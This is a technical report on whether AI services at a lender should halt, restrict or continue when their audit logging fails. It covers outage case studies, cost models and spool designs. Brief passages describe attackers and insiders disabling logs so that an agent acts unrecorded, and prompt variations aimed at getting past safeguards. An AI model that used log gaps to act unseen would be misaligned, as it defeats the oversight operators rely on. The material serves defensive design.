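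These arguments are strong for functions whose records people are likely to need, such as changes of payment details, but much weaker for telling a customer when a branch opens. The lender can also limit the temptation to neglect repairs by setting a repair deadline, like those for trucks and private aircraft, instead of stopping everything.

### The case for continuing

Some people will need the service while logging is down. A customer who loses a bank card at midnight may ask the assistant how to block it. Refusing to answer harms the customer immediately, whereas the missing record matters only if someone later needs it. A halt rule also makes the service depend on logging, which it doesn't need in order to answer.

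In several documented outages, a failure in record-keeping has spread to the service itself. On 25 November 2020, Kinesis, an AWS system for streaming data, broke down. Cognito, which handles logins for AWS customers, used Kinesis to collect usage data. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020), this collection was "best effort", and local buffers allowed Cognito to cope with short interruptions. This interruption lasted long enough to expose a hidden bug that made the login servers wait on their full buffers. Errors had increased sharply by 7:01 a.m., and Cognito did not return to normal until 2:18 p.m. Unsent metrics also filled the memory of servers behind Lambda, an AWS service that runs customers' code on demand, and caused errors there for more than four hours.

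Postponing audit records can be worse than dropping them. GitLab's *2026-05-12* (2026) describes how postponed audit jobs used up the memory of the system that queues GitLab's background work. Several machines failed, the backlog passed 12 million jobs, and errors affected almost all services. When staff postponed audit jobs again on 19 May, the system apparently began to requeue the same jobs at hundreds a second instead of about 20. Memory use had reached 35 GiB by the time an engineer switched to dropping the jobs, and it started to fall three minutes later.

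A new record-keeping tool can also overload the systems around it. In August 2025, PagerDuty, which alerts engineers to faults, was introducing a feature to let customers audit the use of their API keys, the credentials programs use to reach a service. A coding error made the feature register a new sender with PagerDuty's message system for every request, adding about 4.2 million extra senders an hour. According to PagerDuty's *August 28 Kafka Outages* (2025), the worst period lasted 38 minutes, and at the peak PagerDuty rejected about 95% of events sent through its API.

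OpenAI had a similar outage in December 2024, though the cause was a new telemetry service rather than an audit log. According to *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the service disrupted all of the company's products for more than four hours. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but the resulting overload had locked them out of the controls they needed to remove the service.

These outages are evidence against letting a log share memory, queues or controls with the service, whichever rule the operator has chosen. None of them came from a deliberate halt rule, and Cognito failed even though its designers had meant it to keep running without its usage data.

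Deliberate halts cause outages too. IBM's *DataPower Low Audit Disk Space* describes a gateway that takes down all its data services when its audit disk is nearly full. *System Halt Caused by Audit Logs Consuming Drive Space*, from the Linux project openEuler, describes an unplanned halt after audit files filled a drive, even though the computer had settings to rotate them. This ordinary storage problem stopped the whole machine, including any functions whose records hardly mattered.

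Restricted service avoids some of this damage. In November 2018, the project-management service Basecamp could no longer add entries to the table that tracked almost everything its users did, because the table had reached a limit of about 2.1 billion. Basecamp (2018) reports that for almost five hours users could read their messages, lists and files but could not add or change anything. The company declined to call this a partial outage and counted it against its uptime record. Read-only service would suit the lender's assistant better than it suited Basecamp, because most of the assistant's customers only want to read something.

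### How halting affects availability

If a service halts whenever its log fails, both the model and the log must be working for a customer to get an answer. When their failures are independent, the availability of the whole service is the product of the two:

0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001, or about 99.8%

In an average month of 43,800 minutes, the model and the audit log would each be down for 43.8 minutes. If the lender halts the service whenever the log fails, the service is down for about 87.6 minutes. If the lender keeps it running, it is down for 43.8 minutes but handles about 131,400 requests without a record while the log is down.

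A second sink that fails independently of the first would change these figures greatly, because both would be down together for only one millionth of the time, or about 2.6 seconds a month. This assumes that the service needs only one working sink and that a hung sink can't block the other, as it can in HashiCorp Vault.

Two sinks often share a network, credential, cloud region or software version. If a tenth of each sink's failures also affect the other, the shared failures alone total 4.4 minutes a month, about 100 times the figure calculated by assuming that the sinks fail independently.

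| Arrangement | Log downtime per month | Service downtime with a halt rule | Unrecorded requests without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sink | 43.8 minutes | 87.6 minutes | 131,400 |
| Two sinks, independent | 2.6 seconds | 43.8 minutes | 130 |
| Two sinks, a tenth of failures shared | 4.4 minutes | 48.2 minutes | 13,200 |

Even when some failures affect both sinks, adding the second removes about 90% of the unrecorded requests. It also makes a halt rule much less disruptive, so an operator with two good sinks has less reason to avoid one. Once it has two sinks, the lender gains more from removing the causes of shared failures than from adding a third sink of the same kind.

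The log and the model can also fail together. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* describes a single internal fault on 30 July 2024 that affected log storage, ECS and Lambda during the same seven-hour period. Such overlap reduces the downtime a halt rule adds, because the rule has no effect while the model is already down. If half of the log's downtime fell within the model's, total downtime under a halt rule would be 65.7 minutes a month rather than 87.6.

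Some engineers would decide on availability alone. *Incident replay — the webhook that froze the cluster (Jetstack)*, a training exercise from iximiuz Labs, recommends failing open unless the operator can prove that the supporting component is more available than the system it guards. The exercise recreates an outage at the software company Jetstack, where a program that had to approve every change to a group of machines became unreachable. The machines then rejected all changes, including those needed to restart the program.

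The outage is a good reason to exempt repair work from a halt rule. But under the recommendation, the lender would keep all three functions running when logging fails, because its log is no more available than its model. The lender would then be accepting an unrecorded change of bank account as readily as an unrecorded answer about opening hours.

### Comparing a missing record with a refusal

When the five questions give conflicting answers, the lender can compare the expected loss from a missing record with the cost of refusing the request. It should refuse when

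p × L × (1 − b) > c

Here, *p* is the chance that someone will later need the record, and *L* is the extra loss if it is missing. A backup log would prevent a share *b* of that loss, from 0 with no backup log to 1 with a perfect one. Refusing or delaying the request causes a loss *c*.

*L* should cover only the loss that the record would have prevented. If a thief diverts a payment and the money is gone whether or not the lender has a record, the payment itself does not count. Both *L* and *c* should include the customer's losses. An operator that counts only its own losses may calculate a negative *L*, because a missing record can save it from paying compensation.

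The values below are illustrative and assume no backup log. For credit scoring, *c* is the cost of making an applicant wait for less than an hour.

| Function | Chance of needing the record (*p*) | Loss if missing (*L*) | Expected loss per request | Cost of refusal or delay (*c*) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that changes payment details | 1 in 10,000 | €20,000 | €2.00 | €0.50 | Refuse |
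| Credit scoring | 1 in 200 | €150 | €0.75 | €0.10 | Queue |
| Customer question assistant | 1 in 50,000 | €2,000 | €0.04 | €0.50 | Continue |

In a month with 43.8 minutes of log downtime, stopping all three functions would cost about €61,500, nearly all of it from refusing the assistant's customers. Continuing with all three would cost about €17,900. Continuing only with the assistant, while refusing account changes and queueing credit applications, would cost about €7,100. Restricting service is cheapest for the lender because its functions differ so much.

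### How the inputs change the answer

Nobody will know these values precisely, so it helps to work out how large an error would change each decision. For the assistant, refusal would become cheaper only if the expected loss were more than 12 times the estimate. For the agent, continuing would become cheaper if the expected loss fell to a quarter of the estimate, so the lender should spend more effort on the agent's figures.

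A backup log with the right fields could make it cheaper for the agent to keep working during an outage than to refuse. The half-kilobyte record shows that a change took place but not what the customer asked for. If it prevents half of the loss, the expected loss falls to €1.00, and refusing is still cheaper. If the lender adds the old and new account numbers and the customer's confirmation, the backup log might prevent 80% of the loss. The expected loss is then €0.40, less than the cost of refusal, and the agent can keep working. Continuing is cheaper when the log prevents more than 75% of the loss.

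For the assistant, the subject of the question matters most. If it advises customers on which mortgage suits them, as in Ojewale and colleagues' invented case, perhaps one answer in 2,000 leads to a dispute, in which a missing record costs €5,000. The expected loss is then €2.50 per unlogged answer, well above the cost of refusing. During a logging outage, the lender could have the assistant decline to give mortgage advice and answer everything else.

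For credit scoring, the choice depends on how long the outage lasts. The average of 43.8 minutes a month could be a short failure every month or one failure of nearly nine hours a year. Few applicants will leave over a short wait, but in a long outage some will go to another lender. If each lost applicant costs €200, waiting costs more than scoring without a record once more than about one applicant in 270 leaves. The lender might queue applications at first and then, if the law and the provider's instructions allow it, start scoring with a backup log.

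The calculation is weak because it treats each missing record as a separate risk. An outage can coincide with a faulty data feed or a bad model update, and then the lender needs thousands of records at once. If one outage in 100 coincided with a fault that affected every application, the expected loss would increase by €1.50 to €2.25. This possibility deserves more weight than its apparent rarity suggests, because the same change can break both the log and the model. An operator should therefore be especially reluctant to continue without records just after an update.

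### Why the calculation cannot override a legal duty

The comparison is useful only after the lender has established that it may lawfully continue. If the credit-scoring provider's instructions forbid scoring without a log, the lender would be wrong to continue just because doing so is still cheaper after adding the probable fine to *L*.

Whoever wrote the prohibition may have taken into account people the lender's estimate leaves out, such as applicants who never discover that the model scored them wrongly. The lender also chose the values in the estimate, which makes it a poor judge of its own case. The calculation would be written evidence that the breach was deliberate.

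The law can also require a service to keep running. A bank that must keep a critical function available under the EU's financial resilience rules can't stop it merely because the expected loss from missing records exceeds the loss from refusing requests. If one rule requires records and another requires continuity, a backup log is probably the only way to comply with both, and the bank needs to build it in advance.

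### The attacker's choice

The calculation so far covers only accidental log failures. An attacker who can break the log can stop the service under a halt rule, or act unseen under a rule to continue. The operator can't prevent both, but it can choose which one to allow for each function.

Stopping the lender's agent clearly does less harm than letting it continue without logs. Refusing 3,600 changes an hour costs €1,800 at the illustrative values, so one unrecorded change that costs €20,000 does as much damage as about 11 hours of refusals. Halting the assistant would cost €81,000 an hour, which gives anyone who wants to hurt the lender a strong reason to trigger a halt. An attacker would gain much less from using the assistant unrecorded, provided that it can't reveal customers' private data. If it normally can, the lender should remove that access during an outage and let the assistant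 answer only general questions.

An attack also raises *p*. Someone who breaks a log on purpose probably plans to do something the log would have shown. If one outage in 50 is deliberate, and one change in 100 during such an outage is fraudulent, the agent's expected loss per change rises from €2 to about €6. Disputes on ordinary days are therefore a poor guide to the risk during an outage, at least for functions that can move money.

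Recent cases suggest that the share of evidence lost to a logging gap depends on how long the attack lasts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, criminals stole a company's API key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A two-hour logging gap would lose less than half a percent of the evidence of the first operation, but could lose most of the evidence of the second.

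A halt rule at the lender would not have helped with the stolen key, because a thief with such a key sends requests straight to the model's supplier. Those requests appear only in the supplier's records, not in the lender's log. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The lender's log is more useful when a thief signs in as a borrower and asks the agent to change an account.

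AI developers disagree about how strictly to require records. Anthropic generally keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on a prompt, sent in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts that some serious risks appear only across several interactions. OpenAI still offers eligible customers its models without keeping their content, and is developing automated checks that work on data the customer stores or encrypts.

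The difference is smaller than it seems. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company also lets eligible organisations use some of these models without retention for a limited time, while live safety filters still check all traffic. Both companies have an interest in defending their policies, but their practice suggests that records are valuable against misuse and that unrecorded use is tolerable for known customers when other safeguards are working. During an outage, the lender could similarly limit its assistant to signed-in customers, and stop it if the safety filter also fails.

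Insiders need separate controls because they may be able to disable the log using access they already have. An engineer who can switch off the agent's log, approve running the agent without it, and change an account could commit an untraceable theft. The lender should divide those powers among different people and keep the backup log under credentials that the engineer does not hold.

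## Building the rule into the serving path

A halt rule works only if software waits for a record to exist before taking its next step. Once the lender has chosen a rule for each function, its engineers must decide which steps wait for which records, what counts as a written record, and what the service does while logging fails.

### Where a request can wait

| Record the service waits for | Step it holds back | What the record guarantees | What a crash just afterwards leaves unknown |
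|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Running the model | Nobody used the model without leaving a trace | Whether the model answered, and what |
| The whole answer | Releasing the answer | The log has everything the customer could have read | Whether the answer reached the customer |
| Each piece of a streamed answer | Releasing that piece | The log has all the text sent so far | Whether the last piece arrived, and how the answer would have ended |
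| The intended action | Calling the tool | The agent attempted nothing that the log lacks | Whether the action took effect |
| The tool's result | Telling the customer | The log shows how the tool replied | Whether the customer heard |

No single function needs all five. Credit scoring mainly needs a record of the inputs and the score before the score leaves the system. If the server crashes earlier, nobody has used the score, and the lender can run the application again. The agent needs records of the borrower's request, the intended change and the result, because a dispute could concern any of them. For the assistant, a record of the question alone is of little use, because the model may give a different answer if the lender asks again.

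The agent should not write its own records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) recommends that a separate component write them for any agent whose identity an outside authority has certified. This component could be a gateway that records each request before forwarding it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) argues that an agent's records of itself are useful telemetry but cannot settle a dispute with an outsider. Both papers are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, and have no official standing. The lender can put a gateway between the agent and the payments database and give only the gateway the database password, so that a bug in the agent cannot skip the record.

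### Streamed answers

Most chat services release an answer while the model is still producing it. When the testing company Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.1 at different settings, the shortest delay before an answer began was 2.27 seconds, and the highest output speed was 69 tokens (word fragments) a second. At those speeds, a 400-token answer would take another 5.8 seconds to finish. If the service held back the whole answer until it was logged, the customer would wait about 8.1 seconds to see any text.

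A good compromise is to collect about a second's worth of text, record it and then release it. The customer sees the first words a second later, but everything the customer sees is already in the log. After a crash, the log may also contain a sentence that the customer never saw. If each piece were released before it was recorded, a crash could leave the log without advice that the customer had seen, and the lender could then deny having given it. If recording fails halfway through an answer, the assistant should stop there and tell the customer that the answer is incomplete.

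Recording each answer in pieces requires many more writes. At 45 new questions a second, about 260 answers are in progress at any moment, and each needs one write a second. Adding a record at the start and end of each answer brings the total to about 350 writes a second. Sharif's draft has a category for records written during a streaming action but does not specify how often an agent should write them.

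### Recording an action before it happens

For the agent, one record of a finished change is not enough. If the server crashes after the payments database has changed the account and before the record exists, the log contains no sign that anything happened. The remedy is to record the intention first and the outcome afterwards. For the borrower who asked at 14:02 for a new account, the steps are:

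1. The gateway writes the intended change, the borrower's approval and a unique operation number to the log.
2. Once the log confirms the record, the gateway sends the change to the payments database with the same number.
3. The database makes the change and saves the number with it.
4. The gateway writes the result to the log, with a reference to the intention.
5. The agent confirms the change to the borrower.

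A crash between steps 1 and 2 leaves a logged intention with no change, and a crash between steps 3 and 4 leaves a change with no logged result. These two cases look identical in the log, but recovery software can tell them apart by looking up the operation number in the payments database. If it finds the number, it writes the missing result. If it doesn't, it can cancel the change or send it again, and the database can use the number to reject a duplicate.

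If the log fails at step 4, the change has already happened, so the gateway should let the confirmation through, note the missing result in the backup log and accept no new changes until the log recovers.

Sharif's draft requires this pair of records when a system that is high-risk under the EU AI Act changes external data, moves money or delegates to another agent. Sharif is concerned with evidence as well as crashes, because a record written after the event can document what the agent did but cannot prove that anyone checked its authority beforehand.

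*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built at Meta on the same principle. An agent may act only after the log has durably stored its intended action and separate checking programs have approved it. After a crash, the design aims to run each action at most once. The restarted component records its restart in the log, and the model then inspects the log and the surrounding systems and proposes repairs, which must pass the same checks. This suits an agent that writes and runs arbitrary code, where no simple lookup would show how much it had done before the crash. However, Balakrishnan and colleagues say they can't guarantee that such a recovery leaves everything in order, so the operation number works better for a change of bank account.

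An operator can add this to an agent it did not write. Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted Claude Code, Anthropic's closed-source coding agent, with hooks that log each action and wait for approval before letting it run.

### What counts as a written record

A program may report a record as written when the record is only in memory, when it is on a local disk, or when another machine has a copy. *Every fast write moves work somewhere else*, an article on database storage, warns that benchmarks may stop timing at any of these points. The difference matters most in a crash. Shaw's database confirmed decisions before they reached the disk, so it lost decisions that clients had already received.

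Measured delays come from different machines and record sizes, so they are only a rough guide. *SSDs, power loss protection and fsync latency* (2026) reports the closest match to the lender's 20 KB record, using 16 KB writes, each followed by a command that forces the data onto the drive. *BtrLog* (Kuschewski, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports delays for 128-byte writes on cloud servers. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports audit write times for an AI agent system.

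| "Written" means | What the record survives | Measured delay | Share of a 2.27-second wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the program's memory | Nothing, if the program crashes | 0.04 to 0.06 ms | Under 0.01% | *Persona-Execution Separation* |
| On a local disk | A crash or power cut, but not the loss of the machine | 0.02 to 3.1 ms | Up to 0.14% | *SSDs, power loss protection and fsync latency* |
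| On the disks of two out of three machines in one data-centre zone | The loss of one machine | 0.07 to 0.19 ms | Under 0.01% | Kuschewski and colleagues |
| On a network disk from a cloud provider | The loss of the server | 0.31 to 0.78 ms | Up to 0.03% | Kuschewski and colleagues |
| In a database behind the application | Depends on the database | 6.3 ms | 0.28% | *Persona-Execution Separation* |
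| In fast cloud object storage | The loss of the server | 6.4 ms | 0.28% | *Every fast write moves work somewhere else* |

A customer already waiting two seconds for a model would not notice any of these delays. Making records tamper-evident adds little delay. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that it made recording 93 times slower, but one processor core still handled about 44,600 events a second, and the lender needs 50. Sharif estimates that signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds. The one slow addition is a timestamp from an outside authority, which takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so the lender should request one per batch of records rather than one per record.

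The disk still has to be fast enough for the volume of records. The slowest drive in the tests, a consumer model, completed only 325 forced writes a second, fewer than the 350 that the lender's streamed answers would need. A data-centre drive completed 44,500. The lender can also force several records onto the disk together, which reduces the load but adds a wait of a few milliseconds.

The main danger is a log write that never finishes, so the gateway needs a short time limit, such as 250 milliseconds, after which it treats the write as failed. At 50 requests a second, a hung log would then hold up about 12 requests at a time, compared with 150 under the three-second wait in the Vault example.

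For credit scoring and the assistant, a local disk is probably enough. The agent's records matter more, so they should be saved on two machines before the agent acts. When Kuschewski and colleagues stopped one of three log machines under heavy load, writes continued, and the typical delay rose only from 0.095 to 0.115 milliseconds.

### Four states

The simplest reliable design is to write every record to the local spool first, even when the central log is working, and have a separate program forward it. The spool deletes a record only after the central log has confirmed it. Customers never wait for the central log, and because the spool is always in use, staff don't discover during an outage that it was never switched on. The service can then move through four states as logging fails.

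| State | Agent | Credit scoring | Assistant | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Runs | Runs | Runs | Full, in the central log within a minute |
| Spooling | Runs for 15 minutes | Runs | Runs | Full, but late |
| Restricted | Finishes changes already begun | Queues applications | Answers general questions only | Backup record |
| Halted | Stops | Stops | Shows a fixed page with telephone numbers | None |

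The agent gets only 15 minutes of spooling because the lender's fraud staff may be watching its changes live. Spooled records are safe, but staff can't see them until the central log returns. If staff can read the spool directly, the agent can spool for as long as the other functions.

Each function has its own share of the spool and its own state, which the following check determines. The limits are starting points for testing, not established values.

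```
every 5 seconds, for each function:
    spool_ok  = a test record reaches the spool disk within 250 ms
                and the spool is under 80% full
    backup_ok = a test record reaches the backup log within 250 ms
    lag       = age of the oldest record still in the spool

    if   spool_ok and lag < 60 seconds:          target = NORMAL
    elif spool_ok and lag < spool_limit:         target = SPOOLING
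    elif backup_ok and restricted_for < 24 h:    target = RESTRICTED
    else:                                        target = HALTED

    if target is worse than state for 3 checks in a row:
        state = target
    elif state is HALTED:
        stay HALTED until a named person approves a restart
    elif target is better than state for 10 minutes without a break
         and the spool is under 50% full:
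        state = the next better state

spool_limit = 15 minutes for the agent, 12 hours for the others
```

Checking the age of the oldest waiting record detects a central log that is slow as well as one that is down. If the log accepted records too slowly, a simple connection test would still pass while the backlog grew for days.

The last part of the check prevents rapid switching. Without it, a spool disk that failed every other minute would make the agent accept changes, refuse them and accept them again, and customers would conclude that the service was broken. The function moves to a worse state within about 15 seconds but needs ten good minutes for each step back to a better state. The gap between 80% and 50% prevents the same switching when the spool is nearly full. The remaining 20% leaves room for the results of changes that the agent has already begun.

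The gateway handles each request without waiting for the state to change. If it can't confirm a request's record within 250 milliseconds, it refuses an account change, holds a credit application in the queue, or writes a backup record for a question to the assistant.

Halting the assistant needs some justification, because the lender estimates that an unrecorded answer costs less than a refusal. But the assistant halts only when the backup log fails along with the central log or spool, or when restricted service has lasted 24 hours. When separate logs fail together, sabotage or a bad software change becomes much more likely, so the lender's estimate, which was made for an ordinary day, no longer applies. The 24-hour limit is meant to make a named manager decide whether to extend restricted service. A customer who has lost a bank card still needs the telephone number during a halt, so the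 fixed page must not depend on the model or the log.

Most services run on several servers, and a broken disk may affect only one. That server should stop accepting new requests while the others carry on. The lender should also save the current state somewhere that survives a restart, as Windows does.

### Sizing and separating the spool

At the lender's 1 MB of records a second, a 100 GB spool lasts 100,000 seconds, about 27.8 hours. That is enough for a failure on Saturday evening to wait for an engineer on Sunday, though not until Monday. The lender might divide it like this:

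| Function | Share of the spool | Data per second | Time to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10 GB | 20 KB | 5.8 days |
| Credit scoring | 20 GB | 80 KB | 2.9 days |
| Assistant | 70 GB | 900 KB | 21.6 hours |

These times assume average traffic. If customers sent three times as many requests during the outage, the whole spool would last 9.3 hours. Separate records for intentions, results and pieces of text add slightly to the amount of data. Sharif estimates that a record with only the required fields takes 500 to 800 bytes, so one extra record per request would add at most 4%.

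The lender may be able to save much more by not storing the same text repeatedly. In a 30-second test task, Balakrishnan and colleagues' agent wrote about 80 KB to its log, and 70 KB of that was the standing instructions the model received at the start. If the lender's records repeat the same instructions, it can store each version once and refer to it by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text.

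The central log must also be able to catch up. After 12 hours, the spool holds 43.2 GB. If the central log can accept 3 MB a second, it clears the backlog in six hours while also taking new records. If it can accept only 1.2 MB a second, clearing the backlog takes 60 hours, and a second outage in that time would begin with a partly full spool.

A spool is useful only if it keeps working when the main log doesn't, so the two should share as little as possible:

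- **Disk.** If the spool and the main log's files are on one disk, a full disk stops both. The spool needs its own space, which temporary files and downloaded models can't use up.
- **Credential.** The program that forwards records needs a credential for the central log, but writing to the spool should need none. If the lender encrypts the spool with a key that it must fetch over the network, one expired credential can still stop both. A public key stored on the server avoids this, because the server can use it to encrypt records without being able to read them back.
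- **Configuration change.** A faulty change to the record format can make the spool and the central log reject every record at the same moment. The lender should change one of them, watch it for a day and then change the other.

Extra copies don't remove the risk of a shared software fault. Kuschewski and colleagues' design can keep copies on six machines in three data-centre zones, but it still writes every record to local disks because one bug could crash all six programs and erase their memory.

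According to Kuschewski and colleagues, a cloud server's own disks keep their data through a power cut but can lose it when the server fails or the customer gives it up. Many operators let software remove servers automatically when traffic falls. Before removing a server, that software must check that the server's spool is empty, or it will delete records that exist nowhere else.

### The minimal backup record

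When neither the central log nor the spool is usable, the backup log should hold at least five facts about each request:

- the time;
- the user;
- the model version;
- the action, such as "answered a question" or "changed a loan account", and whether it succeeded;
- a hash of the full request and answer.

Half a kilobyte is a realistic size for an audit record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that adds 512 bytes and about 0.05 milliseconds per event and stores the full content elsewhere.

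This record can't show whether the borrower approved the new account number or what the agent told her. The hash helps only if someone else has an exact copy of the conversation. If the borrower downloaded a transcript from the service, the lender can hash that file and check for a match. A screenshot won't work, because changing a single character changes the whole hash. Offering every customer a transcript during an outage would make the backup log much more useful.

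Backup records also can't show whether any events are missing. In tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder detected every case of edited, deleted or reordered entries. But they explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because an event that never reaches the recorder leaves no entry to check.

To keep working through an outage, the agent would need the larger backup record from the cost comparison, which includes the account numbers and the borrower's approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends also recording the tool and arguments used for an action, where the inputs came from and how many times the action ran.

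### Services that keep no prompts

Some services deliberately keep neither prompts nor answers, and keeping fuller records can drive users away. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on that model because Anthropic's retention requirement would have exposed the private questions. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists "no data retention" among the features of Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5.

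Such a service normally keeps only the minimal record. The operator can still apply a halt rule, since a failed write means that nobody can later establish who used the service and when. But nobody can use even a perfect log to resolve a dispute about what the model answered. That limitation is reasonable for a company that sends its own trade secrets to a model and can keep its own copies, but it would be a problem for the lender's borrowers, who would have to prove what a bank's assistant told them.

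Sharif's draft goes further and bans raw inputs and outputs from audit records. An operator that needs them must keep them in a separate system with its own access controls. This makes the audit log safer to share, but the two stores can fail separately. The lender should save the content before writing the record that points to it, because otherwise a crash can leave a record that points to nothing. Content without a record is a smaller problem, but it may include personal data that nobody can find by the customer's name. A daily job should match such content to a record or delete it.

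Hashing doesn't protect short, predictable content. A ten-digit account number has only ten billion possible values, and a computer can try them all within hours. Sharif's claim that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data is therefore true of a long conversation but not of an account number. The lender should use a keyed hash, which an outsider can't test guesses against without the secret key.

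AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends removing personal data before a record reaches storage. This suits most of the assistant's logs, but an automatic filter could remove the account number from the agent's record, which is what a dispute would be about. Encrypting that field is safer than deleting it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events can read only those three. The protection depends on the operator's cooperation, since anyone who obtains a higher-level key can read a whole batch.

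Even records without content reveal a good deal about users. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that the identifiers linking an agent's steps also let someone follow a user's activity from one service to another. A spool also leaves customers' conversations on every server, which is another reason to encrypt it and to delete each record once the central log has it.

### What current software and draft standards specify

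Current guidance covers the contents of a record in far more detail than the response to a failed write. Sharif's draft comes closest to a halt rule. If a record must come before a payment, an agent that can't write the record would violate the requirement by making the payment. But the draft never states this, and it doesn't specify whether a record in memory counts. If a crash prevents a record, the agent must add an entry documenting the gap when it resumes. In a high-risk system, a break in the chain of records must trigger an alert within an hour.

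Operators should be careful with the draft's legal claims. It says the AI Act's high-risk duties apply from August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus had already postponed that date, and it describes ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard, as a standard on system life cycles.

Kühlewind and Birkholz leave enforcement during a session out of scope, because their architecture is designed to establish afterwards what happened. They propose registering important records with an independent service before the records leave the operator's systems, "or as soon as network conditions permit", which allows a delay without limiting it. The AWS guidance recommends particular fields, unalterable storage and retention periods, but doesn't cover what to do when a write fails. Graylog's *What is the OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI*, a vendor's summary of a risk list from the software security non-profit OWASP, advises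 logging agent activity continuously but leaves the operator to decide what happens when logging stops. NIST's general control on logging failures, AU-5, remains more useful than any of these, although it leaves the choice of response to the organisation.

Agent software varies more. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, can save an agent's progress only when a task ends, while the next step is running, or before the next step begins. A crash can lose everything since the start of the task under the first setting and the latest step under the second. These saved states are meant for resuming work, not for auditing, but a developer who relies on them as a log should choose the third setting. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' design, an agent can't act at all when its log is unavailable. The design assumes a highly available log and includes no restricted service for when it fails.

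Two small open-source projects have explicit rules for a failed audit write, although they show what a developer can build and are not evidence of established practice. AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide* describes a gateway with a queue of audit events. When the queue is full, the gateway refuses high-risk actions and any action that changes data, but still allows low-risk reads. If the database rejects an audit record, the gateway refuses the call regardless of risk and marks itself as unready so that new requests go to another server. According to the guide, every one of these rules is backed by a test, but it lists none for a full audit queue or a failed audit write.

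ShadowAudit's *Fail-Closed Enforcement* describes a similar tool that blocks an agent's action after an internal error. When an audit write fails, the tool blocks the action "depending on configuration", but the guide doesn't name the setting or its default. A developer could easily install ShadowAudit to make an agent fail closed and still have one that acts without a record.

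## Detecting that records are being lost

A halt rule usually takes effect when a log write fails or times out. When records are lost silently, no such error reaches the gateway, so the service keeps running with an incomplete log.

Logging pipelines sometimes lose records they have already accepted. One of Microsoft's logging agents, a program that collects records on a server and uploads them, can do this when it can't reach central storage. According to Microsoft's troubleshooting guide, the agent keeps retrying, eventually only once every 8.5 hours, and discards the oldest data when its buffer is full. The buffer holds 100 MB by default and 1.5 GB at most. At the lender's 1 MB a second, the default buffer would fill in 100 seconds and the largest in about 25 minutes.

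In other cases, no record is ever created. A program may ignore a logging error, or a new version of the lender's agent may change accounts through code that nobody connected to the log, so it never attempts a log write that could fail.

### Three well-documented losses

Late on 2 September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring agents began interrupting log uploads from several of its cloud services. SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* attributes the bug to a faulty fix for a limit in the logging service. The affected products included Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which security teams use to look for attacks. Ferreira's summary of Microsoft's own review, in *Multiple Services*, says the problem was detected on 5 September and that a temporary workaround reduced the failures but may have delayed some logs. Petri's *Microsoft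 Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* says the gap ended on 19 September, while Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* gives 3 October. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that the data was "partially incomplete" but gave no percentage.

A rule that halts services on write errors would probably not have triggered. The fault occurred during upload, after the services had produced their records, and customer-facing services stayed up. An alarm on the age of the oldest record waiting for upload would have been more likely to detect the problem.

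Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, lost about 55% of the logs it normally sends to customers during roughly 3.5 hours on 14 November 2024. At its usual rate of 4.5 trillion records a day, that is about 360 billion records. According to Cloudflare (2024), a bug delivered a blank configuration to the program that forwards logs, as if no customer had asked for any. Staff noticed and reversed the change in under five minutes. By then, an old failsafe, meant to prevent log loss when the configuration was unavailable, had started forwarding every customer's logs. The buffering system behind it had to handle about 40 times its usual number of buffers and stopped responding. It had protections against overload, but nobody had configured them, and staff had to reset and restart it.

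The servers handling web traffic were several steps away from the overloaded buffers, so they probably received no error that could have triggered a halt. A rule tied directly to the buffers would have triggered one, but it would have taken websites offline to protect their logs.

The audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office documents, missed some records even though nothing had broken down. The log normally shows which files Copilot opens for a user. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that the log did not show the access if the user asked for a summary without a link to the file. A researcher at Pistachio, a security training company, found this by chance on 4 July 2025 while testing a feature that used the log. Microsoft scheduled a full fix for 17 August and told the researcher that it had no plans to notify customers.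 Another researcher had found the same problem about a year earlier, so it had probably existed for at least that long. The share of records affected is unknown.

According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the gap was in the content of Copilot's audit events, so an event could exist without naming the file. No halt rule based on write errors could have caught this, and counting records might not have either.

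### AI services in 2026

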